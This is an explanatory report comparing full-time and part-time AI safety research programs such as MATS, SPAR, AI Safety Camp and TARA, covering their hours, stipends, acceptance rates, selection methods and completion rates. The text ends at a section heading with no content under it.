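# Full-time and part-time programs for entering AI safety research

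## The two formats and the hours they ask for

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls research programs the most common route into a research role from outside the field.

The programs all work in much the same way. Each participant is matched with a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises the project and usually meets the participant about once a week. The project lasts around three months, and participants often work on it in a small team. By the end, they are expected to produce a conference paper, a preprint, a post on a research forum such as LessWrong, or sometimes a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). Programs call their participants fellows, scholars,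 mentees or team members, but there is no real difference in role.

The two formats differ in how much of the week they take. A full-time residential program takes about 40 hours a week for weeks or months, usually in one city and with a stipend. A part-time program takes roughly 5 to 20 hours a week, usually online and without pay, and participants fit it around a job or a degree. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide published on LessWrong in May 2026, makes nearly the same distinction, between "part-time, unpaid, online" fellowships and "full-time, paid, on-site" ones.

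### The main programs

MATS, in Berkeley and London, is the best-known full-time program. Participants work on their own research projects and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also see a research manager, a staff member who tracks their progress and helps when they get stuck, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into teams of three or four under one supervisor. They spend the first week comparing possible projects and the other twelve writing and submitting a paper. The Astra Fellowship, run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, also pairs participants with senior mentors and research managers, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

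Anthropic and OpenAI run their own programs. Anthropic's has taken more than 200 participants since early 2025. The company's researchers pitch project ideas, which participants choose among and shape. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship as a pilot in April.

The largest part-time program is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which offered more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round. People apply to individual projects, and each mentor decides whom to take. AI Safety Camp (AISC) also forms teams around projects, but a research lead runs each one. The lead wrote the proposal, does the research alongside the team, and often isn't a senior researcher. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers), which opens with a week in person. Apart Research starts people in a 48-hour hackathon, moves the best entries into a "studio" of four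 to six weeks, and picks its fellows from there. The Future Impact Group also runs a part-time fellowship.

The table gives recent terms, as of late 2026.

| Program | Hours a week | Length | Place | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 40 | 10–12 weeks | Berkeley or London | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| LASR Labs | Full-time | 13 weeks | London | £15,000, plus food and flights |
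| Astra (Constellation) | Full-time | About 5 months | Berkeley, with a London hub | $8,400 a month |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 40 | 4 months | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK or Canada | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Full-time | About 21 weeks | Berkeley or remote | Monthly stipend |
| SPAR | 5–20 | 3 months | Remote | None |
| AI Safety Camp | 10 | 3 months | Online | None |
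| MARS | 8–15 or more | 1 week, then 8–10 weeks | Oxford for the first week, then remote | None; free travel, lodging and meals for the first week |
| Apart Fellowship | 10–30 | 4–6 months | Remote | None by default |

OpenAI promises a stipend in its fellowship announcement but gives no amount or weekly hours; the *Roadmap* lists the fellowship as full-time. SPAR told applicants in 2025 that it did not pay participants, and the *Roadmap* still listed it as unpaid in 2026. The terms for MARS come from an event listing, Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026). That listing puts the opening week in Cambridge, but a notice from the organizers at the Oxford Mathematical Institute moved it to Oxford.

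The stipends are also further apart than they look, because some programs quote them by the week and others by the month. Anthropic's $3,850 a week comes to about $16,700 a month, roughly twice Astra's stipend and more than two and a half times that of MATS. MATS houses and feeds its participants, so the difference in what people can save is smaller. Larkin's directory lists a lower MATS stipend of $1,250 a week, but MATS's own figure is safer to use. MATS offers $19,200 for its summer 2027 cohort, which is three months at $6,400.

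### From weekly hours to total hours

Multiplying the weekly hours by the number of weeks gives each program's total research time. SPAR's spring 2026 round ran from February 16 to May 16, or about 13 weeks, so a participant on a project requiring 5 hours a week put in about 65 hours, and one on a project requiring 20 hours a week put in about 260. AI Safety Camp, at 10 hours a week over a similar period, comes to about 130.

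MATS takes 480 hours over twelve full-time weeks, or 400 hours in the ten-week autumn 2026 cohort. If full-time means 40 hours a week, LASR's thirteen-week program takes 520 hours, Anthropic's four-month program about 690, and Astra's five-month program about 870.

A twelve-week MATS cohort takes between three and four times as many hours as an AI Safety Camp. It takes more than seven times as many hours as the lightest SPAR project, but less than twice as many as a 20-hour one. The gap between the lightest and heaviest SPAR projects is therefore proportionally larger than the gap between the heaviest and MATS, so participation in SPAR alone is a poor indication of how much research someone did.

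The Apart Fellowship makes the distinction between full-time and part-time even less clear. According to a copy of its program page, Apart Research asks for 10 to 30 hours a week over four to six months, or about 170 to 780 hours in total. The top of that range is well above the hours in a MATS cohort, though spread over twice as many months. MARS is more compact, at about 100 to 190 hours if its opening week counts as 40, not including some preparatory work in the weeks beforehand.

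These totals are what the programs expect, and people may work more or less. They also don't separate out the hours spent keeping a project running. A one-hour weekly meeting takes a fifth of a 5-hour week but a fortieth of a 40-hour week. Programs also differ in how they count meetings. AI Safety Camp's 2024 edition required at least 5 hours a week, including the team meeting. Its eleventh edition, from January to April 2026, expected 10 hours a week and attendance at weekly meetings, so the minimum had at least doubled in two years.

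Extensions matter more than any of this. After the main program, MATS participants can apply for another 6 to 12 months of research, funded at $7,680 a month, and MATS reports that more than 80% of applicants get it. At 40 hours a week, an extension adds 1,040 to 2,080 hours, two to four times the length of the original program, so a MATS alumnus may have done twelve weeks of research or well over a year. Among the part-time programs, SPAR offers an optional continuation and AI Safety Camp encourages teams that work well together to keep going, but their participants still fit the research around other commitments.

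### Where the part-time programs came from

AI Safety Camp is the oldest of the part-time programs. It began in 2018 as an in-person event and moved online in 2020. The camp is unusually open to new kinds of project because a team needs a research lead with a proposal but doesn't need an established supervisor. Projects listed for the eleventh edition range from tests of classifiers that monitor AI models to a YouTube channel about the risk of losing control of AI, and one project recruited organizers for a protest group.

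SPAR began in spring 2023, when the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants. It borrowed the model from student groups at Stanford and Oxford, and most of the name from Stanford's. University groups already ran introductory reading courses on AI safety, but next steps for technically strong students who had finished one were less common. Several groups had tried small research programs and had run short of mentors and organizers. SPAR's organizers thought a single program across many universities, with one team handling the administration, could avoid both shortages.

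SPAR and MATS have differed from the start in who supervises participants, a deliberate choice by SPAR's organizers. MATS, then called SERI MATS, kept a very high bar for mentors and mostly chose well-established researchers. The Berkeley group behind SPAR thought that graduate students, and some of MATS's own participants, could supervise undergraduates well if they had good project ideas. Accepting these mentors allowed SPAR to grow.

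In late 2024 SPAR, by then on its fifth round, passed to Kairos, a new organization that supports people early in AI safety careers. agucova (2024), in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!*, described the spring 2025 round as the first under the new management. According to DailyRemote's 2026 job advertisement *Head of SPAR*, the program runs two rounds a year, each with more than 400 participants and 130 mentors. That is over ten times the size of SPAR's first round.

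### What else changes with the hours

The two formats are hard to compare mainly because the *Roadmap*'s labels for them each combine hours, location and pay. A person who moves from a part-time program to a full-time one usually also moves from remote work to a shared office and from no pay to a stipend. The full-time program is also harder to get into. The *Roadmap* puts acceptance at roughly 20% for SPAR, which is part-time, and 5% for MATS, which is full-time.

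Each of these could affect someone's career, apart from the hours. The *Roadmap* points out that participants in an online program mostly talk to their own mentor and teammates, whereas on site they can meet all the other mentors and participants, as well as anyone else who works in the building. A stipend lets people take part who could not otherwise afford to. Computing budgets also differ. A technical participant in MATS's winter 2027 cohort can spend up to $16,000 a month, while a whole MARS team gets a little over $2,000. A program that rejects nineteen out of twenty applicants will tend to have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing.

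If MATS participants publish more than SPAR participants, the extra hours are one of at least five possible causes, and comparing publication counts alone can't separate them. To isolate the effect of hours, a study would need to randomly assign people from one admitted pool to 10 or 40 hours a week, with the same mentors and pay.

Full-time programs usually meet in person and part-time ones remotely, so the programs that depart from this pattern are the most useful to look at. Location is the most flexible part of the arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept remote participants, Constellation considers them in rare cases, and MATS decides case by case during the main program and lets people do the extension from anywhere. The AI Alignment Foundation goes furthest, with a fellowship it runs with the company AE Studio. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* offers $12,000 for eight weeks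 of full-time research, all of it remote except for a closing event in Los Angeles. TARA (the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator) and MARS are part-time, but TARA brings its participants together in person, and MARS does so for its first week.

Pay follows hours much more closely, because someone who gives up 40 hours a week needs an income. Every full-time program in the table pays a stipend. Part-time programs generally don't, and the exceptions pay little. The *AI Security Fellowship*, a four-month remote program for experienced cybersecurity professionals, pays $1,000 to $2,000 as participants reach milestones. Apart's 2026 fellowship in secure program synthesis (generating software with proofs that it is safe) is unpaid by default, but Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis* invites people to request a stipend if they could not take part without one.

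Even the weekly hours do not always match the full-time or part-time label. A single SPAR project typically takes 5 to 20 hours a week, but SPAR's older rules did not limit how many projects a person could take on at once, and an organizer would check on anyone whose commitments passed 30 hours a week.

MATS makes the reverse exception, cutting the commitment to 20 hours a week for "exceptionally strong candidates with significant concurrent responsibilities", though participants on a J-1 visa cannot work part-time in the United States. Over twelve weeks, that comes to 240 hours, about the same as a heavy SPAR project, but with MATS's mentors and research managers. Comparing these participants with their full-time colleagues would isolate the effect of hours better than any comparison between MATS and SPAR. The comparison would still be biased, since MATS grants the shorter week only to people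 it expects to do unusually well.

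## Who gets into each format, and who is left out

Acceptance rates cover only people who apply. Many others don't apply because they couldn't accept a place, and these people differ between full-time and part-time programs.

### Who can take up a place

Full-time residential programs require people to put almost everything else aside for about three months. Someone with a job usually has to resign or negotiate unpaid leave, with no guarantee of work in the field afterwards. Students need a gap in their degree, and parents need childcare. Anthropic told applicants for its first cohort that they could have coursework and other obligations only if they could still spend 40 hours a week on research.

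ARENA's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches the machine learning skills safety researchers use. It doesn't offer mentored research, but participants need the same freedom to leave home. ARENA selected 35 people for its summer 2026 round, and eight of them (23%) couldn't come, for various personal reasons. (The figure in its summary is 30 offers, but 35 fits better with the 27 who started.) Those eight had been motivated enough to pass a coding test and an interview. The figures don't include people who saw the dates and didn't apply.

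The short time between offer and start date makes it harder to join for someone who has to give notice at work, find a subtenant and get a visa. ARENA sent its decisions about six weeks before the course began. LASR Labs sends offers in November for a program that starts on January 11.

Some programs require work authorization, while others help participants get visas. The Anthropic Fellows Program requires full-time work authorization in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Its remote option doesn't help an engineer in Nairobi or Bangalore who lacks that authorization. MATS lists a J-1 visa among its benefits, and the listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offers London as a fallback for people who can't get into the United States. LASR Labs supports visa applications through a British government exchange scheme.

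Part-time online programs avoid nearly all of this. SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 309 participants in 55 countries, according to Kairos. ARENA's 26 finishers came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. Comparing the number of countries favors SPAR because its group was much larger, and 26 people could not come from 55 countries. The number also doesn't show how many participants live in each country, and most could live in two or three.

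AI Safety Camp's budget for its tenth edition, in 2025, suggests that about a quarter of the people eligible for a stipend lived in low-income countries. The camp set a maximum of $28,000 in stipends for team members in those countries and $78,000 for all other team members, at $1,000 each. The share among all participants may be lower, since the camp offers stipends only to people who say the money would help their work. In its appeal for the twelfth edition, the camp mentions newcomers from India and from fields such as law and hardware design.

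Part-time programs require spare time, and participants are usually unpaid. Ten hours a week on top of a full-time job takes up most evenings or a large part of every weekend. The *Roadmap* warns that someone hoping for a strong first paper will probably need several programs in a row. Three SPAR projects at 20 hours a week would take about 780 unpaid hours, more than a whole MATS cohort. People who work two jobs or care for relatives can rarely manage that.

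Some people without money can do a full-time program more easily than a part-time one. A recent graduate with no savings and no dependants can live on a MATS stipend for twelve weeks, but may need to do paid work during the hours that SPAR would require. Both formats suit carers badly. AI Safety Camp tries to help participants financially when it has funds. Linsefors (2024) said in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* that people from low- and middle-income countries would get priority if the camp couldn't pay everyone, because a small sum goes further there.

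It is hard to say how many people each of these barriers keeps out, but application numbers give a hint. Jacob reported in *Lateral Workshop applications* that the Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received more than 700 applications for its first cohort. ARENA's five-week program received 571. Many mid-career professionals seem interested when the commitment is small, though some of them might also have accepted a longer one.

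Applying takes time too, especially for the full-time programs. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag kept a log of seven applications. SPAR took 9 hours, MATS 22 and Astra about 17, including coding tests and trial tasks. MATS and Astra also asked for two references, which SPAR did not. That is an obstacle for self-taught applicants who have never worked with a researcher. But LASR Labs, which is also full-time, asked for no references, and its application took about 4 hours up to the final interview, which yeedrag declined.

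### How the programs choose

MATS has published the most detail about its selection. In summer 2026 it reviewed applications centrally for the first time, in three stages. A language model first removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It then scored everyone else, and the best went on to apply to particular mentors, who drew up ranked lists. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the numbers:

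| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a trial task or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS's scoring works against applicants from distant fields. For experimental research, the track most applicants chose, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. A biologist whose experience counted as distant could therefore score at most 80%. This makes sense for a twelve-week program meant to produce results quickly, but it also rules out some very good scientists before a mentor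 considers them.

SPAR and AI Safety Camp don't hold all applicants to a single standard. SPAR's mentors choose their own applicants and often look for something specific, such as economics, technical writing or experience with one programming tool, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. SPAR also welcomes people from biology and philosophy, though research experience always helps. In AI Safety Camp, research leads interview applicants and pick their own teams. Someone who would do badly on a general score can still get in if they have what one project needs.

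Several full-time programs have formal requirements that are just as open, but the standard for admission is high. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, published papers or earlier work in machine learning. LASR Labs has taken undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and chemistry and physics PhDs who were new to AI safety. The *Roadmap* estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person admitted to a full-time program has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or the equivalent.

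ARENA's figures also point to an experienced intake. Of the 26 people who finished the program in summer 2026, 12 had a PhD or were working on one, and eight were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships when they arrived. Only one was working as a software engineer. The format doesn't explain this mix, because earlier rounds under the same conditions drew mostly mid-career engineers.

The share of MATS applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, while the share with a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). MATS's commentary describes the opposite trend, toward fewer formal credentials. It may be based on the figures for the tenth cohort, but those add up to only 75%, so they can't show which trend is correct.

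Women are a minority in the full-time programs that publish figures. They made up 31% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants who gave their gender, up from 24% three cohorts earlier. Among these applicants, 8.3% of the men and 7.0% of the women met the mentors' standard, a gap small enough to be chance, according to MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026). The imbalance at MATS therefore comes mostly from who applies. At ARENA, 7 of the 26 finishers were women, down from 10 of 29 in the previous round. SPAR and AI Safety Camp don't seem to have published a comparable breakdown, so it is unclear whether the part-time format brings in more women. It might, if women more often have children or relatives to look after, but this is a guess.

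### Acceptance rates and the 2026 surge

Until recently, SPAR was much easier to get into than MATS. Yeedrag puts SPAR's acceptance rate for autumn 2025 at about 18%, which implies roughly 1,700 applicants for 309 places. The next round drew 2,400 applicants, and the number rose to 6,000 in the second half of 2026. Kairos (2026) expected to admit "well over 500" of those 6,000.

Five hundred out of 6,000 is 8.3%, so the true acceptance rate is somewhat higher, perhaps 9 or 10%, which is about half of what it was a year earlier. Applications grew two and a half times in six months, while the number of places grew by perhaps a quarter or a little more.

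Applications to other programs also grew, though less sharply. ARENA's rose by about half between its last two rounds, and MATS's rose by about 70%, from 1,296 to 2,210. MATS had already become far more selective in its early years. It admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round of open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025.

| Program | Format | Round | Applicants | Admitted | Acceptance rate |
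|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Part-time | 10th edition, 2025 | 405 | About 100–160 | About 25–40% |
| SPAR | Part-time | Autumn 2025 | About 1,700 | 309 | About 18% |
| SPAR | Part-time | Autumn 2026 | 6,000 | Over 500 | Over 8% |
| Apart Fellowship | Part-time | Typical | n/a | n/a | About 2–8% |
| ARENA | Full-time course | Summer 2026 | 571 | 35 | 6% |
| MATS | Full-time | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
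| Pivotal | Full-time | Typical | n/a | n/a | About 3% |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Full-time | Second cohort, 2025 | Over 2,000 | 32 | At most 1.6% |

Some of these figures are estimates, including AI Safety Camp's acceptance rate. The camp received 405 applications, up 65% on the year before, for the 32 projects in its tenth edition, but it didn't report how many people it accepted. Its stipend budget implies a little over 100 team members, and the ninth edition had 159 participants, so the number was probably between the two. Even the lower figure gives an acceptance rate of about 25%. The *Roadmap* describes the camp as more selective than SPAR, which looks wrong on these numbers.

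The figure for Apart comes from multiplying two rates in the *Roadmap*. Between 5% and 20% of hackathon entries get into the studio, and about 40% of studio participants become fellows. An unpaid, part-time fellowship can evidently be as hard to get into as MATS. Pivotal, a nine-week program in London, reports its own acceptance rate and puts the rate for similar programs at 1 to 5%.

Anthropic's figure covers one early cohort. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* also reports 32 places for 2,000 applicants. But most of the program's 200 or more participants were in other cohorts, which may have had quite different acceptance rates.

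### Why the rates mislead

An acceptance rate depends on who counts as an applicant. MATS made offers to 5.7% of everyone who applied in summer 2026, but to 15.7% of those who reached the mentors. For summer 2025, the rate rises from 4.3% to about 7% if one counts only people who completed every stage.

SPAR's acceptance rate is also higher for people who apply to more projects. In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The *Roadmap*'s figure of roughly 20% is the rate for the middle group.

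The chance of success for each application was much lower. If a person sends *n* applications and each has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Using the middle of each range, *p* is about 9% for people who applied to one or two projects and about 5% for the other two groups. Each extra application was therefore a little less likely to succeed, perhaps because people started with the projects that suited them best, but the total chance still rose. Some of that increase may also be because people willing to write eight applications are probably keener than average.

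SPAR's most popular project that autumn received 249 applications, and its least popular received five. With 309 participants on 80 projects, the average project took about four people. If the most popular project also took four, it accepted 1.6% of its applicants, the same rate as the Anthropic Fellows Program. The least popular could have accepted nearly all of its applicants. For this reason, SPAR advises people to look beyond famous mentors.

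Many people also apply to several programs at once, often in both formats. Yeedrag applied to SPAR and MARS as well as to MATS, Astra, LASR Labs and ERA, another full-time fellowship. MATS and MARS rejected the application, while SPAR, Astra and ERA accepted it. Each rejection lowers a program's acceptance rate, even when the applicant gets in elsewhere. The share of people who get into at least one program must therefore be higher than the acceptance rate of any one comparable program suggests. It is unclear how much higher, because the programs look for similar things and the same strong applicants tend to get several offers.

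Kairos reports that many of the new applications in SPAR's surge seem weaker. The number of strong ones has also grown, but more slowly. Many applicants said recent events, such as the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, prompted their interest, so a good number may be quite new to the subject.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 800 of the 2,400 earlier applicants were strong, and all 400 places went to strong applicants. Their chance of admission was then 50%. If the number of strong applicants rises by half, to 1,200, and places rise to 500, their chance falls to 42%, while the overall rate halves, from 17% to 8%. The surge therefore only slightly reduces a strong applicant's chance, and weak applicants had little chance before it.

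SPAR's acceptance rate is now fairly close to MATS's, but the two programs may not be equally hard to get into. Most MATS applicants have decided that they could leave home and work full-time for three months, and more than a quarter had applied before. SPAR's applicants risk much less by applying. Comparing the two standards properly would require knowing how the same people fared in both.

### Do part-time programs find people whom others miss?

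AI Safety Camp's organizers accept that their participants are on average less accomplished than those at MATS. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, has argued that this is by design. In her view, MATS looks for the best people and gives them the best mentors, but that leaves hundreds of people worth mentoring and dozens who could mentor them. A program with a lower bar gives those people a chance to show what they can do. Linsefors points out that some camp participants later get into MATS, which should persuade anyone who trusts MATS's judgment that the camp found good people before MATS recognized them.

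MATS (2026) checked how well applications predicted the ratings that mentors later gave participants. Depending on the cohort, the full application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. Applicants who did well on the coding test were more likely to get in, but their mentors rated them no higher. The test may still be useful, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, most of whom were good programmers. Still, applications predicted ratings so poorly among those admitted that MATS has almost certainly rejected some people who would have done well.

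The camp also admits people on different grounds. Tristan Williams, who led a project there, wrote on its fundraising page that SPAR would probably have wanted a more experienced leader, whereas the camp judged the application largely on the idea. Marcel Mir joined the ninth edition straight after a law degree and got a first chance to work on AI governance. Both were supporting the camp's appeal for money, so they are not a random sample, but they show what kind of person the camp can reach.

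The movement of some people from the camp to MATS is weak evidence, because Linsefors doesn't say how many there were and it isn't clear that MATS had overlooked them. MATS could have overlooked them only if they had applied before and been rejected, and some may have chosen the camp first because they had a job or weren't yet sure about the field.

Even people whom MATS once rejected might have got in later without the camp. About 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). Among people who reached the mentors in the experimental track, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%, a smaller relative gap. Returning applicants may have improved through a part-time program, a job, a degree or ARENA's free online material, or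 they may just have written a better application the second time. People who had been far from getting in also probably didn't try again, which would raise the success rate of those who did.

In *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), MATS found that applicants who listed more kinds of earlier involvement in AI safety, such as courses and research programs, were only slightly more likely to be ranked. If one picks a ranked and an unranked applicant at random, the ranked one has listed more kinds about 52.5% of the time (counting ties as half), where chance would give 50%. But this count treats a weekend course and a three-month SPAR project as equal, so it is weak evidence on whether SPAR in particular helps people get into MATS. A reference from someone at an AI safety organization predicted ranking better than the count did, and a part-time project is one way to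 get such a reference.

Yeedrag's log shows how hard it is to tell which route got an applicant into a full-time program. Yeedrag got into SPAR, rewrote their résumé, was rejected by MATS and then got into Astra. SPAR may have made the difference, but Yeedrag already had a first-author conference paper and an internship testing AI systems for weaknesses, and had several more chances at other full-time programs after the MATS rejection.

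The case for part-time programs is stronger for people who couldn't have attended a residency. For a parent with a steady job, it doesn't matter how accurately MATS selects. A part-time project may be the only mentored research open to them that year, and SPAR's reach across 55 countries suggests that many people are in a similar position. They could still study alone or wait until their circumstances change, so at most, the part-time format reaches them sooner or more easily.

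SPAR could use its own records to get a fair estimate of how many participants would have reached a full-time program or a job in the field without it. It says that mentors often have more strong applicants than places, and that the difference between those they accept and those they reject can be small. SPAR could follow applicants who were narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected for two years and compare how many in each group reached a full-time program or a job in the field.

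## Who finishes and who drops out

Some people admitted to these programs don't finish. The number depends partly on the format, and even more on how each program defines finishing.

### What counts as finishing

A completion rate is the number of people who met a program's finishing conditions divided by the number who started. A program can require people to attend most sessions or finish a project, or it can count everyone who hasn't dropped out. The same group can have very different completion rates under these rules.

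AI Safety Collab Germany's completion rate depends on how completion is defined. The course is a part-time introduction with weekly discussion groups and two to three hours of preparation, so it is much lighter than a research program. It accepted 82 people for its summer 2024 round. Sixty came to at least one session, and 38 completed the course, which is 63% of those who started but 46% of those accepted. Participants handed in only two projects, which were optional. If the course had required a project and nobody had changed their behavior, the completion rate among those who started would have been 3%.

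Retention rates for full-time programs, too, depend on whether they are measured against everyone selected or only those who started. ARENA kept 26 of the 27 people who started its summer 2026 round, or 96%, but that was 74% of the 35 people it had selected.

None of the 36 participants in MATS's 2024 extension left during the four months, so its completion rate was 100%. About 75% published their results in some form, such as a paper, a forum post or code, and that would have been the completion rate if MATS had required publication. An attendance requirement would also have changed the rate, since 17% of those who signed up for the London office used it little or not at all, though they may have worked well at home. The 100% is therefore hard to compare with the rate of a program that requires both attendance and a project.

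### Published completion figures

TARA has the clearest figures of the part-time programs. It teaches ARENA's material to people who can't leave their jobs or families for a residency. For its first round, from March to May 2025, TARA chose 21 participants from 46 applicants on written applications alone. They met in Sydney and Melbourne from 9:30 to 5:00 every Saturday for 14 weeks. Each session began with an hour's lecture, and participants programmed in pairs with help from a remote teaching assistant. They spent the last three weeks on projects.

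To complete TARA, participants had to attend at least 10 of the 14 sessions and present a project. Nineteen of the 21 (90%) did. The other two may have quit or missed too many Saturdays. ARENA reports only that one person left partway through, so TARA's completion standard looks stricter, and the real gap between the programs may be smaller than the six points between TARA's 90% and ARENA's 96%.

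TARA also asked the 19 finishers how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum on their own. Their average answer was 41.8%, and nine answered 30% or lower. The gap between that average and the 90% completion rate is not a reliable measure of TARA's effect, because the completion rate includes the two people who didn't finish and the survey doesn't. The question also covered the whole curriculum, while TARA taught only part of it. And people who have just enjoyed a course may underrate what they could have done without it.

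Still, the answers fit what ARENA's participants reported. They estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken about 9.6 weeks instead of five. One said that ARENA had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", which they thought was a bigger benefit than speed.

TARA's rate is a poor guide to most part-time programs, though, because its participants met in person every week. The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp is a closer match. Its participants studied ARENA's material online for five weeks, then spent a week together in Helsinki working on projects. About half took part full-time. The rest studied part-time and covered a smaller selection of the material, which each chose with an organizer.

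*Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reports that 8% of participants dropped out. The organizers had aimed for no more than 33%, a figure that people who had run similar programs considered respectable. The 8% must be one person, whether the organizers counted from the 13 who accepted places or the 12 in the final group. The full-time and part-time tracks had the same organizers and admissions process, which would have made them well suited to comparison, but one dropout is too few to compare their dropout rates.

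Larger and less selective online courses lose a larger share of their participants. A summer 2021 seminar on the safety of artificial general intelligence admitted 168 people to weekly online discussions, and about 120 (71%) attended at least three quarters of the sessions. In AIS Collab Germany's winter 2023 round, 63 people came to at least one session and 30 (48%) finished.

SPAR and AI Safety Camp, the two largest part-time research programs, don't appear to have published a completion rate. Linsefors's closing report on the camp's ninth edition gives the number of participants but not how many were still active at the end. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* covers what alumni of earlier editions went on to do, rather than how many participants finished. Kairos (2026) gives the expected number of SPAR participants and describes plans for better support, but doesn't give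 the number who finish.

TARA has since grown. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reports about 75 acceptances across six cities for the first round of 2026. A completion rate for that round would be much more informative than one based on 21 people. The results TARA (2026) gives applicants include satisfaction scores and the later careers of 15 graduates from 2025, but no completion rate.

### How length affects dropout

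TARA and ARENA teach from the same curriculum, so they are the best available pair for comparing the formats, though both are courses rather than mentored research programs. In TARA, 10% of participants dropped out, compared with 4% in ARENA. But TARA lasted almost three times as long, which gave people more time to drop out.

One way to account for the programs' different lengths is to assume that the same share of the remaining participants, *w*, leaves each week, so the share left after *n* weeks is (1 − *w*)^*n*. For TARA, (1 − *w*)^14 = 19/21, so *w* is about 0.71%. For ARENA, (1 − *w*)^5 = 26/27, so *w* is about 0.75%. The two programs therefore lost people at almost the same weekly rate. At ARENA's rate, 90% of participants would finish a 14-week program, the same as at TARA.

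The comparison looks quite different per hour of training, with TARA losing about 6% of its participants per 100 hours and ARENA about 2%. TARA's fourteen Saturdays of seven and a half hours come to 105 hours, and its participants studied for another 3 hours and 25 minutes in a typical week, for a total of roughly 150 hours. ARENA takes about 200 hours if its weeks are 40 hours long.

Both calculations are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. An organizer needs the weekly dropout rate to predict how many people will still be there in June, and the hourly rate to plan for delivering a fixed amount of training. The part-time format does worse on the hourly rate simply because it takes longer. TARA's organizers estimated that the full ARENA curriculum would take 25 weeks of Saturdays. At a dropout rate of 0.71% a week, 84% of participants would finish it.

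These figures are based on three people, two who didn't finish TARA and one who left ARENA. If everyone in both programs had been equally likely to drop out, at least two of the three would have come from TARA about 40% of the time. So the data can't show that the formats differ, or that their weekly dropout rates are the same.

The table applies the same calculation to the other programs.

| Program | Format | Rule for finishing | Started | Finished | Completion rate | Weeks | Loss per week |
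|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS extension, 2024 | Full-time | Not leaving | 36 | 36 | 100% | 16 | 0% |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | Full-time | Not leaving | 27 | 26 | 96% | 5 | 0.75% |
| Finnish bootcamp | Both | Not leaving | 13 | 12 | 92% | 6 | 1.3% |
| TARA, 2025 | Part-time, in person | 10 sessions and a project | 21 | 19 | 90% | 14 | 0.71% |
| 2021 seminar | Part-time, online | Three quarters of discussions | 168 (admitted) | About 120 | 71% | 7 | About 5% |
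| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | Part-time, mostly online | Course's own standard | 63 | 30 | 48% | 8 | About 9% |

Dropout rates differ far more among the part-time programs than between TARA and ARENA. Participants dropped out of AIS Collab Germany about twelve times as fast as they dropped out of TARA, although the German course was shorter and took much less time each week. Part-time study alone can't explain that difference. One likely reason is that the German course accepted nearly everyone who applied, while TARA accepted fewer than half. Another is that TARA's participants had paid a deposit.

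None of the 36 people in MATS's sixteen-week extension dropped out. At TARA's weekly rate, about four would have. But everyone in the extension had already finished a ten-week program and had a mentor's endorsement, and they had generally won their own funding from a grantmaker. Anyone likely to drop out had probably left by then, so the extension doesn't show how many people would finish a full-time program they had just joined.

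SPAR's completion rate is hard to guess because dropout rates vary so widely between programs. If a 13-week round of 500 people lost participants at TARA's weekly rate, about 455 (91%) would finish. At the German course's rate, about 150 (30%) would. SPAR's mentors choose their participants carefully, so its completion rate is probably closer to the higher figure, but confirming this would require SPAR's own data.

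Assuming a constant weekly loss is also a simplification. Attendance at AIS Collab Germany fell from about 78% to 38% in the summer 2024 round and then rose to about 48% at the end, so some people who had stopped coming later returned. In most programs, people are probably most likely to drop out in the first few weeks, when they find out what the work is like. If so, adding weeks to the end of a program would cause fewer dropouts than the formula predicts.

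### Why people leave

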